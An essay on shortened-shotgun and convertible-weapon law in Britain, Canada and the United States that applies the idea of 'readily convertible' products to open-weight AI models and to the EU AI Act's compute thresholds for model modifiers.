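A British defendant also has much less protection than an American one if he did not know the barrel was short. In *Staples*, the US Supreme Court required proof that the owner knew of the feature that brought his gun under the Act. In England and Wales, prosecutors must prove only that the defendant knew he possessed something, whatever he thought it was, according to *Firearms*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance. Someone who unknowingly bought a second-hand shotgun with a barrel half an inch under the limit might well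 be acquitted in the United States, but could not use his ignorance as a defence in Britain.

A small difference in barrel length can greatly change the sentence. For possessing a shortened shotgun with a 31 cm barrel and an overall length above 60 cm, the maximum is seven years and there is no minimum. If the barrel is 29 cm, the maximum is ten years, and the court must give an adult at least five unless it finds exceptional circumstances. The Sentencing Council's *Firearms* guideline sets starting points of six to eight years for offences in the most harmful category. Because the sentence can depend on length, the CPS asks for a written description with measurements, and for photographs of the weapon beside a scale. The examiner measures the barrel from the muzzle to the point where the charge explodes.

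### When a converted gun keeps its class

Fitting a long barrel to a shortened gun does not always make it an ordinary gun again in law. Under section 7 of the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988, some weapons that have ever been of a prohibited kind stay prohibited, whatever anyone does to convert them. The Home Office guide gives the examples of a Bren machine gun bored smooth and adapted to fire single shots, and a pistol fitted with a 24-inch smooth barrel. Both remain prohibited, even though neither can still do what Parliament banned it for.

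An exception covers self-loading and pump-action shotguns that were prohibited only because their barrels were under 24 inches. Some of these guns are made to take interchangeable barrels, so a person might buy one with a long barrel without knowing that a previous owner had used a short one. Ignorance would not have been a defence to a possession charge, so Parliament protected such buyers through the gun's classification.

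Under a separate rule, a section 1 weapon that has ever had a rifled barrel (one with spiral grooves) shorter than 24 inches remains in section 1 even if someone converts it into a shotgun. Dealers again have an exception for repairs.

Neither rule mentions an ordinary shotgun that someone has cut down, so its legal status depends on the type of gun and how much they cut off. In each of these cases, a dealer might later fit a new barrel longer than 24 inches.

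- **A double-barrelled gun cut to 20 inches.** It was never prohibited, and its barrel was never rifled. On the wording of section 7, it appears to become an ordinary shotgun again.
- **A double-barrelled gun cut below 30 cm, or below 60 cm overall.** It has been a prohibited weapon, and the exception covers only self-loading and pump-action guns. It stays prohibited permanently.
- **A pump-action gun, 46 inches long with a 28-inch barrel, cut by five inches.** The barrel is now 23 inches and the gun 41 inches overall, so only the barrel made it prohibited. The exception applies, and the gun leaves section 5.
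- **The same pump-action gun cut by seven inches.** The barrel is 21 inches and the gun 39 inches overall. It was prohibited for its overall length as well, so the exception does not apply and the new barrel makes no difference.

The person who shortened the barrel can still be prosecuted in all of these cases, because he committed the offence when he made the cut. This applies even after a moderate cut, when British law still permits the gun itself.

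### Canada and the Grizzly

Section 84 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) sets limits of 457 mm for the barrel and 660 mm overall, equivalent to the American 18 and 26 inches. It prohibits a firearm below either limit if someone has adapted it from a rifle or shotgun, "whether by sawing, cutting or any other alteration". This part of the definition does not cover a gun that was short when it left the factory.

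For example, the Dominion Arms Grizzly came from the factory with an 8.5-inch (216 mm) barrel. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, reported in about 2012 that anyone with an ordinary gun licence could buy one for $399, with no special restrictions. An owner who sawed a standard shotgun down to the same length had a prohibited firearm and faced up to five years in prison. The same was true if he cut the barrel to 17 inches, twice the length of the Grizzly's. Under the wording of section 84, trimming even an inch off a Grizzly would also have made it a prohibited firearm.

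The rule on adapted guns was still in the Code in May 2026. But the government can also prohibit particular firearms by regulation, so a model that was lawful in 2012 may not be lawful now.

Doug Carlson, a retired police officer who had worked on firearms regulation in Ontario, told Global News that the Grizzly was no use for hunting and looked like "something that's just to shoot people". Blair Hagen of the National Firearms Association replied that short-barrelled shotguns were becoming more popular for defence against bears and other wild animals because a full-length gun gets in the way. Ownership records partly supported both men. About half of the 3,077 short shotguns from Dominion Arms were in British Columbia, most of which is grizzly country, but only about a sixth of all 3,077 belonged to people with rural postcodes.

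Carlson's objection is hard to answer if short shotguns are dangerous because they are easy to hide, since a short factory barrel is as easy to hide as a sawn one. The better defence of the Canadian rule is that the two kinds of gun tend to have different owners. Someone who buys a short shotgun from a shop has a licence and has dealt with a seller, while someone who saws one down at home may have no licence and may never have dealt with a seller. But this defence is about who is likely to misuse a gun, and the rule applies equally to licensed owners who saw down their own.

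Canada's ban on cutting guns down also left manufacturers free to make short shotguns, and it did not keep such guns scarce. Solomon Friedman, a firearms lawyer, explained that few companies had made them because American law restricted them, but that some had begun making them specially for Canada. Canada's register of rifles and shotguns listed 17,645 shotguns with barrels under 18 inches before the government deleted most of it. Per person, that is about as many as the United States had on its register in 2021, although the American total includes police weapons.

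Other parts of section 84 also depend on a gun's past. An automatic firearm remains prohibited even if altered to fire one shot at a time, much like the Bren gun in Britain. An unlawfully manufactured firearm is prohibited whatever its size. The rule on cut-down guns is less permanent because it applies to the gun's length "as so adapted", so an owner who fitted a long enough barrel would apparently take the gun out of the definition. The rule is less clear about an owner who replaces a long barrel with a short factory-made one. The owner has not sawn anything, but the swap might count as "any other alteration".

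### Sawn-off shotguns in the crime figures

ONS, the UK's national statistics office, publishes the number of offences in England and Wales in which someone reportedly used a firearm, by principal type of weapon. Its figures show that offences with firearms other than air weapons rose from 6,375 in the year to March 2017 to 6,759 in the year to March 2019. These totals combine all firearms except air weapons, so they don't show how common sawn-off shotguns were.

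Even an exact count of crimes with sawn-off shotguns would not measure how many people cut guns down, because it would miss every shortened gun not used in a recorded offence. If the police never recovered the weapon, the type they recorded would depend on what a witness saw. The series begins in the year to March 2003, and ONS holds no earlier firearms data, so nobody can use it to compare crime before and after the Acts of 1968, 1988 or 1997.

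A low British figure would still be more informative than a low American one, because American criminals can usually get a handgun instead. Britain prohibits most handguns, and shotguns are the easiest firearms to own lawfully there, so a British criminal has more reason to cut one down. If few did so, the seven-year penalty might partly explain it, but so might the difficulty of getting any gun.

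### Object, act and history

Lawmakers can regulate the finished object, the act of changing it, or its history. The British limits of 30 cm and 60 cm apply to the finished gun, regardless of who made it short. Section 4 punishes the act of shortening it. Canada's rule on adapted guns depends on both the gun's history and its current measurements. The table applies the federal or national rules to four double-barrelled or pump-action shotguns, all more than 26 inches long overall. The American column gives the statutory rule, which ATF has stopped enforcing.

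| Shotgun | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-action, made with an 8.5-inch barrel | Needs registration | Prohibited | Lawful with an ordinary licence, unless a regulation bans the model |
| Pump-action, cut to 8.5 inches | Needs approval before cutting | Prohibited, and the cut is a crime | Prohibited |
| Double-barrelled, made with a 20-inch barrel | Ordinary shotgun | Needs a firearm certificate | Ordinary shotgun |
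| Double-barrelled, cut to 20 inches | Ordinary shotgun | Needs a firearm certificate, and the cut is a crime | Ordinary shotgun |

A violation is easiest to prove when the rule is about the object, because the police need only the gun and a ruler. Such a rule also covers guns that were made short at the factory. But it can punish a holder who did nothing to the gun and, in Britain, one who did not know that it was short.

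By itself, a ban on shortening shotguns covers only the person who did the cutting, and prosecutors have to show who that was. This may be impossible if the gun has passed through five owners. Britain avoids this problem by also making possession an offence, so the police can charge the current owner without finding out who cut the gun.

When a rule depends on an object's history, an inspector cannot apply it by measurement alone. He can often work out a gun's history by looking for signs of cutting and comparing the barrel with the manufacturer's specifications. A compute threshold for AI models also depends on history, but inspecting a model's weights is not enough to establish how much compute was used to train it. Such a threshold can also produce results as strange as the Grizzly's. For example, if only pre-training compute is counted, the European limit puts Mistral Large 2 in a stricter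 class than the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A capability threshold is closer to the British limits on size, since a tester can apply it to a finished model without knowing where the model came from.

Neither British nor Canadian law makes the original manufacturer liable when someone else shortens a gun's barrel. A British seller must check that the buyer has a certificate, but if the seller does so and the buyer saws the barrel off a week later, neither the seller nor the manufacturer has committed an offence under section 4.

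## Products sold ready to convert

The maker of an ordinary shotgun is not legally responsible if a customer saws it down, but American law is sometimes stricter with a seller whose product needs very little work to become a controlled weapon. Courts can treat such a product as the controlled weapon from the moment of sale. The Supreme Court refused to do this for one product in 1992 but agreed to do it for others in 2025. A legislature can also restrict the product's sale while leaving it legal to own, as California has done since July 2026 with pistols that convert easily into machine guns.

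### A pistol that could become two rifles

Thompson/Center Arms made a single-shot pistol called the Contender. Briefly in 1985, it also made a kit with a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel that could turn the pistol into a rifle in a few minutes. The National Firearms Act controlled neither the pistol nor a rifle with a barrel of 16 inches or more. But a buyer who fitted the stock and kept the pistol's 10-inch barrel had a short-barrelled rifle, which the Act did control.

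ATF told the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as a short-barrelled rifle, even if nobody ever assembled one. The company paid the $200 making tax on a single set and sued for a refund. It won in the U.S. Supreme Court in 1992 by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why. Justice David Souter wrote the plurality opinion, for three of the five.

Souter began with the Act's definition of "making", which covers manufacturing and "otherwise producing" a weapon as well as putting one together. If "making" meant only assembly, the other words would add nothing. He concluded that a seller makes a short-barrelled rifle by packaging a full set of parts that can be assembled only into that weapon. He took the same view of a lawful gun packaged with extra parts whose only use is to convert it, such as a carbine with all the parts needed to make it a machine gun.

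The Contender set fitted neither description, because someone who wanted both a pistol and an ordinary rifle had a good reason to buy it. Souter found nothing in the Act's text or history to settle whether the mere possibility of assembling a short rifle was enough. He therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule was relevant in this tax case because the same definition applied in prosecutions, where a maker could go to prison without having meant to break the law.

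Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas also found the Act ambiguous, but they rejected Souter's test. Scalia pointed out that the Act doesn't mention whether a set of parts has another use. Congress had expressly covered combinations of parts for machine guns, silencers and destructive devices, but not for rifles. He also relied on the company's intentions, since its instructions told buyers that making a short rifle without permission was illegal and the stock carried a carved warning. Souter replied that this would let the maker of a short rifle escape liability by carving a warning on it.

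Justice Byron White and the other three dissenters thought the law covered the set because a buyer could readily assemble a short rifle from it, even though the package also included a long barrel. White accused the Court of closing one loophole, for unassembled parts, and opening another just as large, for sellers who include a part with a lawful use. Justice John Paul Stevens added that lenity exists to give people fair warning, which the company had received in 1985 when ATF told it how the agency read the law. The company could challenge that reading in court with only $200 at stake.

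White's objection is strong because Souter never said how useful the extra part had to be. A seller who wanted to supply short rifles might avoid the law just by adding a cheap long barrel. But seven justices, three on Souter's side and four on White's, agreed on a narrower point, that a set of parts with no use except to make a controlled weapon already counts as that weapon.

Souter also distinguished evading a tax from avoiding it. Selling a complete kit for a short rifle without paying the tax is evasion, but a seller has a right to design a product that falls outside the law. A developer who stops training just below a compute threshold likewise avoids the rule without breaking it.

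### Kits that take half an hour

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make or sell firearms to hold a licence, keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and ensure that guns carry serial numbers. Its definition of a firearm includes any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, and names starter guns, which normally fire blanks at sporting events, as an example. It also includes a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

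In recent years companies began selling kits for building a pistol at home. Some maintained that a kit was not a firearm and that they therefore needed no licence or serial numbers. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that covered kits and part-finished frames that a buyer could readily complete. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before ATF could enforce the rule, and a federal appeals court held that no kit, however complete, could be a firearm under the Act.

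The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, examined one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available videos.

Gorsuch first had to show that the kit was a "weapon". He argued that people often use the name of a manufactured thing for an unfinished one, as when someone buys a flat pack from IKEA and calls it a table. The Act does not define "readily", so he took his standard from the starter gun. A starter gun cannot fire bullets as sold, because its maker deliberately blocks the barrel, so it can be a firearm under the Act only because people can readily convert it. An earlier court had found that a person with no specialised knowledge could convert one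 in less than an hour with a commonly available tool. The Polymer80 kit took no more time, effort, expertise or special equipment, so it also met the standard.

This reasoning sets no maximum time. Work that a beginner can finish in under an hour is quick enough, but the Court did not decide whether three hours or a weekend would be.

ATF's rule lists factors for judging whether an item can readily be converted. The Court's summary includes the time, ease, expertise and equipment required, and whether the other necessary parts are available. The regulation also lists expense, scope (how much of the item has to change) and feasibility (whether the work would damage the item or stop it functioning). It gives none of the factors a fixed weight.

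The plaintiffs had argued that ATF could not regulate any kit or any unfinished frame, so the Court could reject their case by finding one example of each that ATF could regulate, and it left the harder cases open. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand, since at some point a kit is too incomplete, or too awkward to build, to count as a weapon. He also did not decide whether ATF may consider the tools, templates and instructions that come with an unfinished frame. He said the ruling would not let ATF treat the receivers of ordinary AR-15 rifles as parts of machine guns, because the NFA is a different statute with different wording.

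Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, worried that a business acting in good faith might struggle to tell whether its product was covered. For violations of the licensing, record-keeping and serial-number rules, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, which protects someone who made an honest mistake. But for a missed background check, they only need to prove that he knew the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this worry was unfounded because a manufacturer in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product.

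Thomas, in dissent, argued that Congress had considered gun parts and chosen to regulate fewer of them. A 1938 Act covered "any part or parts" of a firearm, and the 1968 Act narrowed this to the frame or receiver. In his view, an unfinished frame did not count as either one. The history supports him on loose parts such as triggers and barrels, which ATF agreed it could not regulate under the 1968 definition. It supports him less on nearly complete kits, because that definition plainly includes some weapons that cannot yet fire.

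The rule of lenity, which had decided the case for Thompson/Center, did not help the kit makers, because the majority found the Act clear enough about the products before it. A Polymer80 buyer also had only one thing to build, whereas a Contender buyer could choose to build a lawful rifle. The consequences for the seller were milder too, since a company that sells kits like Polymer80's can keep selling them if it gets a licence, adds serial numbers and runs background checks on its buyers.

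### California's rule on convertible pistols

A semi-automatic pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. An illegal device called a pistol converter, or "switch", makes it fire continuously, and the law then treats the pistol as a machine gun. Neither Glock nor the makers of similar pistols produce converters, and California had already banned possessing them when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1127 (AB 1127) in October 2025. The bill is aimed at the pistols themselves.

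Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers in California may not sell or transfer a "machinegun-convertible pistol". *United States v. State of California* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint against the law, quotes the definition. The pistol must have a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar, an internal component of Glock's design. A person must also be able to convert it readily, by hand or with common household tools, by attaching a converter without further engineering, machining or change to the trigger mechanism.

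A dealer is fined for a first violation, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1127* (2025). He can also lose his licence for a second, and he always loses it for a third, which is a crime.

The law does not prohibit owning these pistols, and some sales remain legal. According to a court order quoted in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (Edwards, 2026), dealers may sell stock they received before 1 January 2026, and private owners may sell to each other through a licensed dealer. Other exceptions cover particular kinds of transfer.

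Manufacturers face no penalty under these provisions, but they lose sales unless they change the design. The law also removes one obstacle to redesign. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell, and a new semi-automatic model normally needs an indicator that shows when a round is in the chamber and a mechanism that prevents firing when the magazine is out. Many older models lack these features and stay on the roster under the earlier rules, but a redesigned version would ordinarily need both. AB 1127 waives this requirement for an older model if the maker changes only the features that made it convertible and submits the new version for testing before 1 January 2027.

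Glock released new pistols, the "Gen 6" and the "V series", in late 2025. The Justice Department says that both still have the cruciform trigger bar, so they meet the first part of California's definition. Dealers might still be allowed to sell them, because a pistol that has the bar but resists a converter would not meet the second part. The Department thinks California will very likely treat virtually all Glocks as convertible. The Department has a reason to read the law broadly, since a ban on nearly every Glock is easier to challenge than a ban on some. The timing suggests that Glock may have been responding to the law, but a new product line is weak evidence that the company has solved the problem the law addresses.

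### The lawsuits

The U.S. Department of Justice sued California on the day the state's Glock ban took effect. In the Department's *Justice Department Sues California to Halt Glock Ban* (2026), Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that California could not ban the country's most popular type of handgun. The suit relies on a 1994 statute about patterns of unconstitutional conduct by law enforcement officers. The Department argues that California's officers would engage in such a pattern whenever they enforced the ban.

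Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused an emergency order on 9 July. She accepted that the claim that the law violates the Second Amendment might have merit, but she called the use of the 1994 statute novel and "not obviously sound". She also found no proof of irreparable harm, because people could still buy the pistols in other ways. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, objects that the right to bear arms is a civil right and that the Department's Civil Rights Division should be able to defend it like any other.

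California could therefore enforce the law while the case continued, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Can California protect its gun control laws?* (2026) reported. On 28 July the Department asked for a preliminary injunction and the state asked the judge to dismiss the case. She scheduled both requests for 8 September. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State Of California* (2026), updated early on 8 September, lists the case as ongoing.

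Gun-rights groups have brought their own challenges. A federal court dismissed the first in April 2026 at the parties' joint request, according to the Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta*. In August, several of the same groups asked the same court for an injunction as part of a wider case against California's handgun rules, according to the coalition's *FPC Moves to Block California’s Glock Ban* (2026).

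The most damaging ruling for laws of this kind came from Connecticut, where Glock joined the trade association NSSF in suing. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Judge Kari Dooley blocked the state's law on 30 September. Supreme Court precedent requires a state to show that a restriction on arms fits the country's history of firearm regulation, and she found that Connecticut had not done so. She also asked why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation when an identical one made 24 hours later did. Connecticut says it will continue to defend the law.

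Her decision does not bind the California courts, but they could find the same question difficult. A California dealer may sell a Glock that arrived on 31 December 2025 but not an identical one that arrived the next day. In July, exceptions like this helped the state by showing that people could still buy the pistols, but they may hurt it later, when a judge considers whether the law has a consistent safety purpose.

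### Should a maker answer for a conversion it can foresee?

Supporters of AB 1127 argue that the manufacturer is best placed to prevent conversions. *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, who co-wrote the law, presents it as a way to make companies redesign their pistols. It cites growing police seizures of converters and a 2022 shooting in Sacramento that killed six people and involved a converted weapon.

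The practical case for regulating manufacturers is that they are few and easy to find, while the people who convert guns are scattered and work in private. Police usually learn of a conversion only after it has happened. According to the Justice Department, Glock had nearly 65 per cent of the American handgun market in 2020 and made about 515,000 pistols for domestic sale in 2021, so one design change would affect a large number of future guns. It would not affect guns already sold. It would also miss the similar pistols that many other companies have been selling since a Glock patent expired in 2020, unless the law covered those too, as California's does.

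Opponents answer that the criminal is the person who fits the converter, and that existing law already punishes him. *California's Glock Ban Sparks Constitutional Showdown*, an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, calls the law "guilt by design" because it restricts a popular pistol over what a few owners might do. The Justice Department makes the point with the sawn-off shotgun, arguing that anyone can turn a lawful shotgun into an illegal one with a hacksaw, and that a state surely can't ban shotguns for that reason.

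A ban on convertible shotguns would be a ban on all shotguns, because no manufacturer can make a practical barrel that a saw will not cut. Pistols differ in an important way, because they do not need a cruciform trigger bar and many semi-automatic models have none. The Department's better argument is that the bar is a safety device that helps to stop a Glock firing if it is dropped. If a redesign made accidents more likely, a rule aimed at a few criminals would put every lawful owner at greater risk. But other manufacturers prevent such accidents in other ways, so the main cost is probably the redesign itself.

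The word "readily" is also vague, so sellers have little warning of what it covers, which is why Kavanaugh wrote about honest mistakes. California's definition reduces this problem by pairing the word with a physical feature, the trigger bar. A dealer can check whether a pistol has the bar, and has to judge how easily the pistol converts only if it does.

Holding makers responsible for foreseeable conversion is easiest to justify when they could sell an equally useful product that is much harder to convert. If every version converts easily, the rule amounts to a ban, which is harder to justify. The case for applying such a rule to open-weight models therefore depends heavily on whether developers can build tamper-resistant ones without unacceptable expense or loss of usefulness.

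### Applying the test to a released model

Anyone who applies this test to a model must first specify what the model might be converted into. For a capability threshold, that is a model that passes a stated test of dangerous ability. If the original testers counted refusals as failures, removing the safeguards could be enough to convert the model. If they tested with refusals disabled, the modifier has to add ability that the model lacked. A tester can then measure the factors in ATF's rule.

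| Factor | In the weapons cases | What to measure for a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 minutes for the kit, under an hour for a starter gun | Working hours and computer time between download and passing the capability test |
| Ease | Simple assembly | Number of steps, and the share of first attempts that succeed |
| Expertise | A newcomer to the kit succeeded | Whether someone with no background in machine learning can succeed using public instructions |
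| Equipment | Common or household tools | The smallest hardware that can do the work, from a home computer to a data centre |
| Parts | Everything in the box for the kit, an illegal converter for the pistol | Whether the data, software and any teacher model are publicly available |
| Expense | A factor in the rule, with no set limit | Total cost of hardware, data and labour |
| Scope | How much of the item has to change | Share of the weights that change, and added compute as a share of the original |
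| Feasibility | Whether the work ruins the item | How much of the model's general ability survives |

Under *Thompson/Center*, it also matters whether the product has another use. A general-purpose open-weight model would almost always pass this test, because people use it for writing, programming and much else. Souter's test would be more likely to catch a narrow add-on, such as a small file of weight changes that only removes a model's safeguards. A licence that forbids harmful modification would make little difference under his reasoning, since it resembles the warning on the Contender's stock. AB 1127 adds the question of whether the original developer could have released a similarly useful model that was harder to convert.

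The factors still need a point of comparison. In *VanDerStok* this was the starter gun, because Congress had already decided that it counted as a firearm. An AI regulator could similarly name one well-documented fine-tuning job and treat a model as ready to convert if converting it takes no more time, skill, equipment or money than that job.

Some conversions will be easy on one factor and hard on another. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a billion tokens of specialised text takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need about 208 hours, which costs roughly $625 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. But one chip cannot hold the model, because its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. That fills twenty 80-gigabyte chips, and training requires further memory. Twenty chips would finish in about ten and a half hours for the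 same rent, but running them together takes more skill than assembling a pistol from a kit. Time and expense therefore support calling the model readily convertible, while equipment and expertise count against it. For a model small enough for a single home computer, all four factors could support it. Only an experiment can show whether training on a billion tokens would bring either model over the capability threshold.

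Testers should also measure what the most capable likely modifier could do to a model, whereas ATF tested a newcomer. ATF's choice made sense because every buyer of a pistol kit has to do the 21 minutes of work. But a model needs to be converted only once. If a skilled modifier publishes the result, everyone else can download it as easily as the original.

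## The European Union: when a modified model gets a new provider

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A company in California or Beijing is a provider if it offers its model in the EU, even free of charge. The Act recognises that people may modify a model into a new one, but it does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under a test the Commission set in July 2025, a modifier normally becomes the provider of the changed model if the change takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

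### Two classes of model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might be.

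The higher class is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to it. Providers' duties differ greatly between the two classes.

| Duty of the provider | General-purpose model | With systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
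| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

Only providers in the higher class have duties aimed at dangerous abilities. A provider in the lower class must document its model and respect copyright, but these rules do not require it to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

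If a provider argues that its model, trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, does not match the most advanced models, the Commission compares it with the best models available at the time. The provider of a model in the higher class can therefore have a good case for removing it from that class two years later. But the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the higher class, because it treats them as a way of meeting the duties that come with that class. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model therefore cannot change its class.

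### Designation below the line

The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the higher class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

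DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP but performs about as well as GPT-5. The Commission could designate the model if it judged that level of performance high enough.

Designation takes effect more slowly than a compute threshold, however. A provider has the extra duties as soon as its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and must usually give notice before training ends. A designated provider has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, an open-weight model may have been public for months, and thousands of people may have copies.

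The Commission may also lack the information it needs. A model that matches the most advanced ones is legally in the higher class whatever its compute. But according to the European Commission, a provider currently has to give notice only if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP or modifies a model already in the higher class by more than a third. The provider of a very efficient model could therefore have safety duties without having to tell anyone that the model exists.

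### How far the open-source exemption reaches

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from three of the duties in the table if it also publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply in the higher class, where open-weight and closed providers have the same duties.

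To qualify for the exemption, a developer must not only publish the weights but also license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to buy a separate licence. Although the developer may not forbid modification, it may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

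### The one-third rule

The European Commission starts from a general principle of EU product law that an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may create a new product. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

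Continuing to train the same model takes the same compute per token, so using a third of the original compute means training on a third as many tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 11 trillion more to become a provider. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

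If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for that model's class, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the higher class and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. For a model above its class threshold, this fallback limit is never higher than the limit under the main rule, so a modifier usually gains by finding out how much compute the original took.

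The two fallbacks differ by a factor of a hundred, and a modifier may not know which one applies. Kimi K3, for example, has 104 billion active parameters. Someone who could not estimate its training compute could train it on about 5.3 trillion more tokens before becoming a new provider if the model is in the higher, more tightly regulated class, but only about 53 billion if it is not.

A new provider's duties depend on the class of the original model. If the original is in the lower class and the modified model stays there, the modifier has to document only what changed, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the new data. A modifier that publishes the model under a qualifying open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duty. If the original is in the higher class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier has to notify the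 Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

To become a provider, a modifier also has to put the model on the market. The Act defines this as supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission includes some internal uses, such as running a model in a process essential to a service for customers. But somebody who retrains a model at home and keeps it there is not a provider, however much compute he uses. Under British law, by contrast, a shotgun owner commits the offence by cutting the barrel, even if he never shows the gun to anyone.

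### From a fixed figure to a share

Three months earlier, the Commission had consulted on a different rule through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for these models. A modifier would become a provider after using a third of that, roughly 3 × 10^21, whatever the size of the original. The safety duties would apply to anyone who used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model already in the higher class. They would also apply to anyone who took a model from the lower class past 10^25 in total, if the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it.

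The table compares how much added compute would make someone a provider under the draft and final guidelines. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for the named models.

| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | Draft: ordinary duties | Draft: safety duties | Final: any provider duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
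| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

For ordinary duties, the final rule is about ten times looser for the small model and about a thousand times looser for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is partly due to the higher threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission raised that threshold because several of the small models used to set the draft figure were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative.

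The main argument for a relative rule is equal treatment. Training a large model on one token takes more compute than training a small one. A modifier of Llama 3.1-405B would have reached the draft's fixed compute threshold after about 1.2 billion tokens, while a modifier of a 7-billion-parameter model could have used about 71 billion. The draft would have imposed paperwork on one company but not on another doing the same fine-tuning job, just because the first started from a larger model.

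That argument justifies a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but the threshold in the final rule also rises with the amount of original training data. If two models are the same size but one was trained on twice as many tokens, modifiers of that one can add twice as many before they become providers. The Commission could reply that new data has less influence on a model already trained on a lot of data. However, its guidelines do not make this point, and it would not hold for data on a narrow subject that the original training barely covered.

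The final guidelines produce an odd result for the largest models. A company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1-405B without becoming a provider, even though that is more than enough compute to put a new model in the higher class. Under the draft, the company would have had safety duties after adding about a quarter of that amount. The final guidelines also omit, without explanation, the draft's rule for modifiers who take a smaller model past 10^25 FLOP.

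### What a third costs

In one example in the guidelines, an H100, a widely used data-centre chip, runs at half its peak speed, or about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, one chip would take about 1.9 million hours to perform a third of 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand chips would take 78 days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the computation would cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it would cost about $6.9 million.

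Cost scales with compute, so reaching the fallback threshold for models in the lower class, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, costs about $56,000 at the faster speed. Reaching the draft's fixed threshold would have cost a little over $5,000. A university group could easily have spent that much on one project, and would have become a provider if it had then put the model on the market. The final rule for large models applies mostly to companies with millions of dollars to spend on training.

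A limit this high is defensible for a rule that imposes evaluation and incident-reporting duties, since a hobbyist could not carry them out anyway. But it also excludes nearly everyone who can change what a model will do, because a modification can matter far more than its small share of the compute suggests.

### Crossing 10^25 from just below

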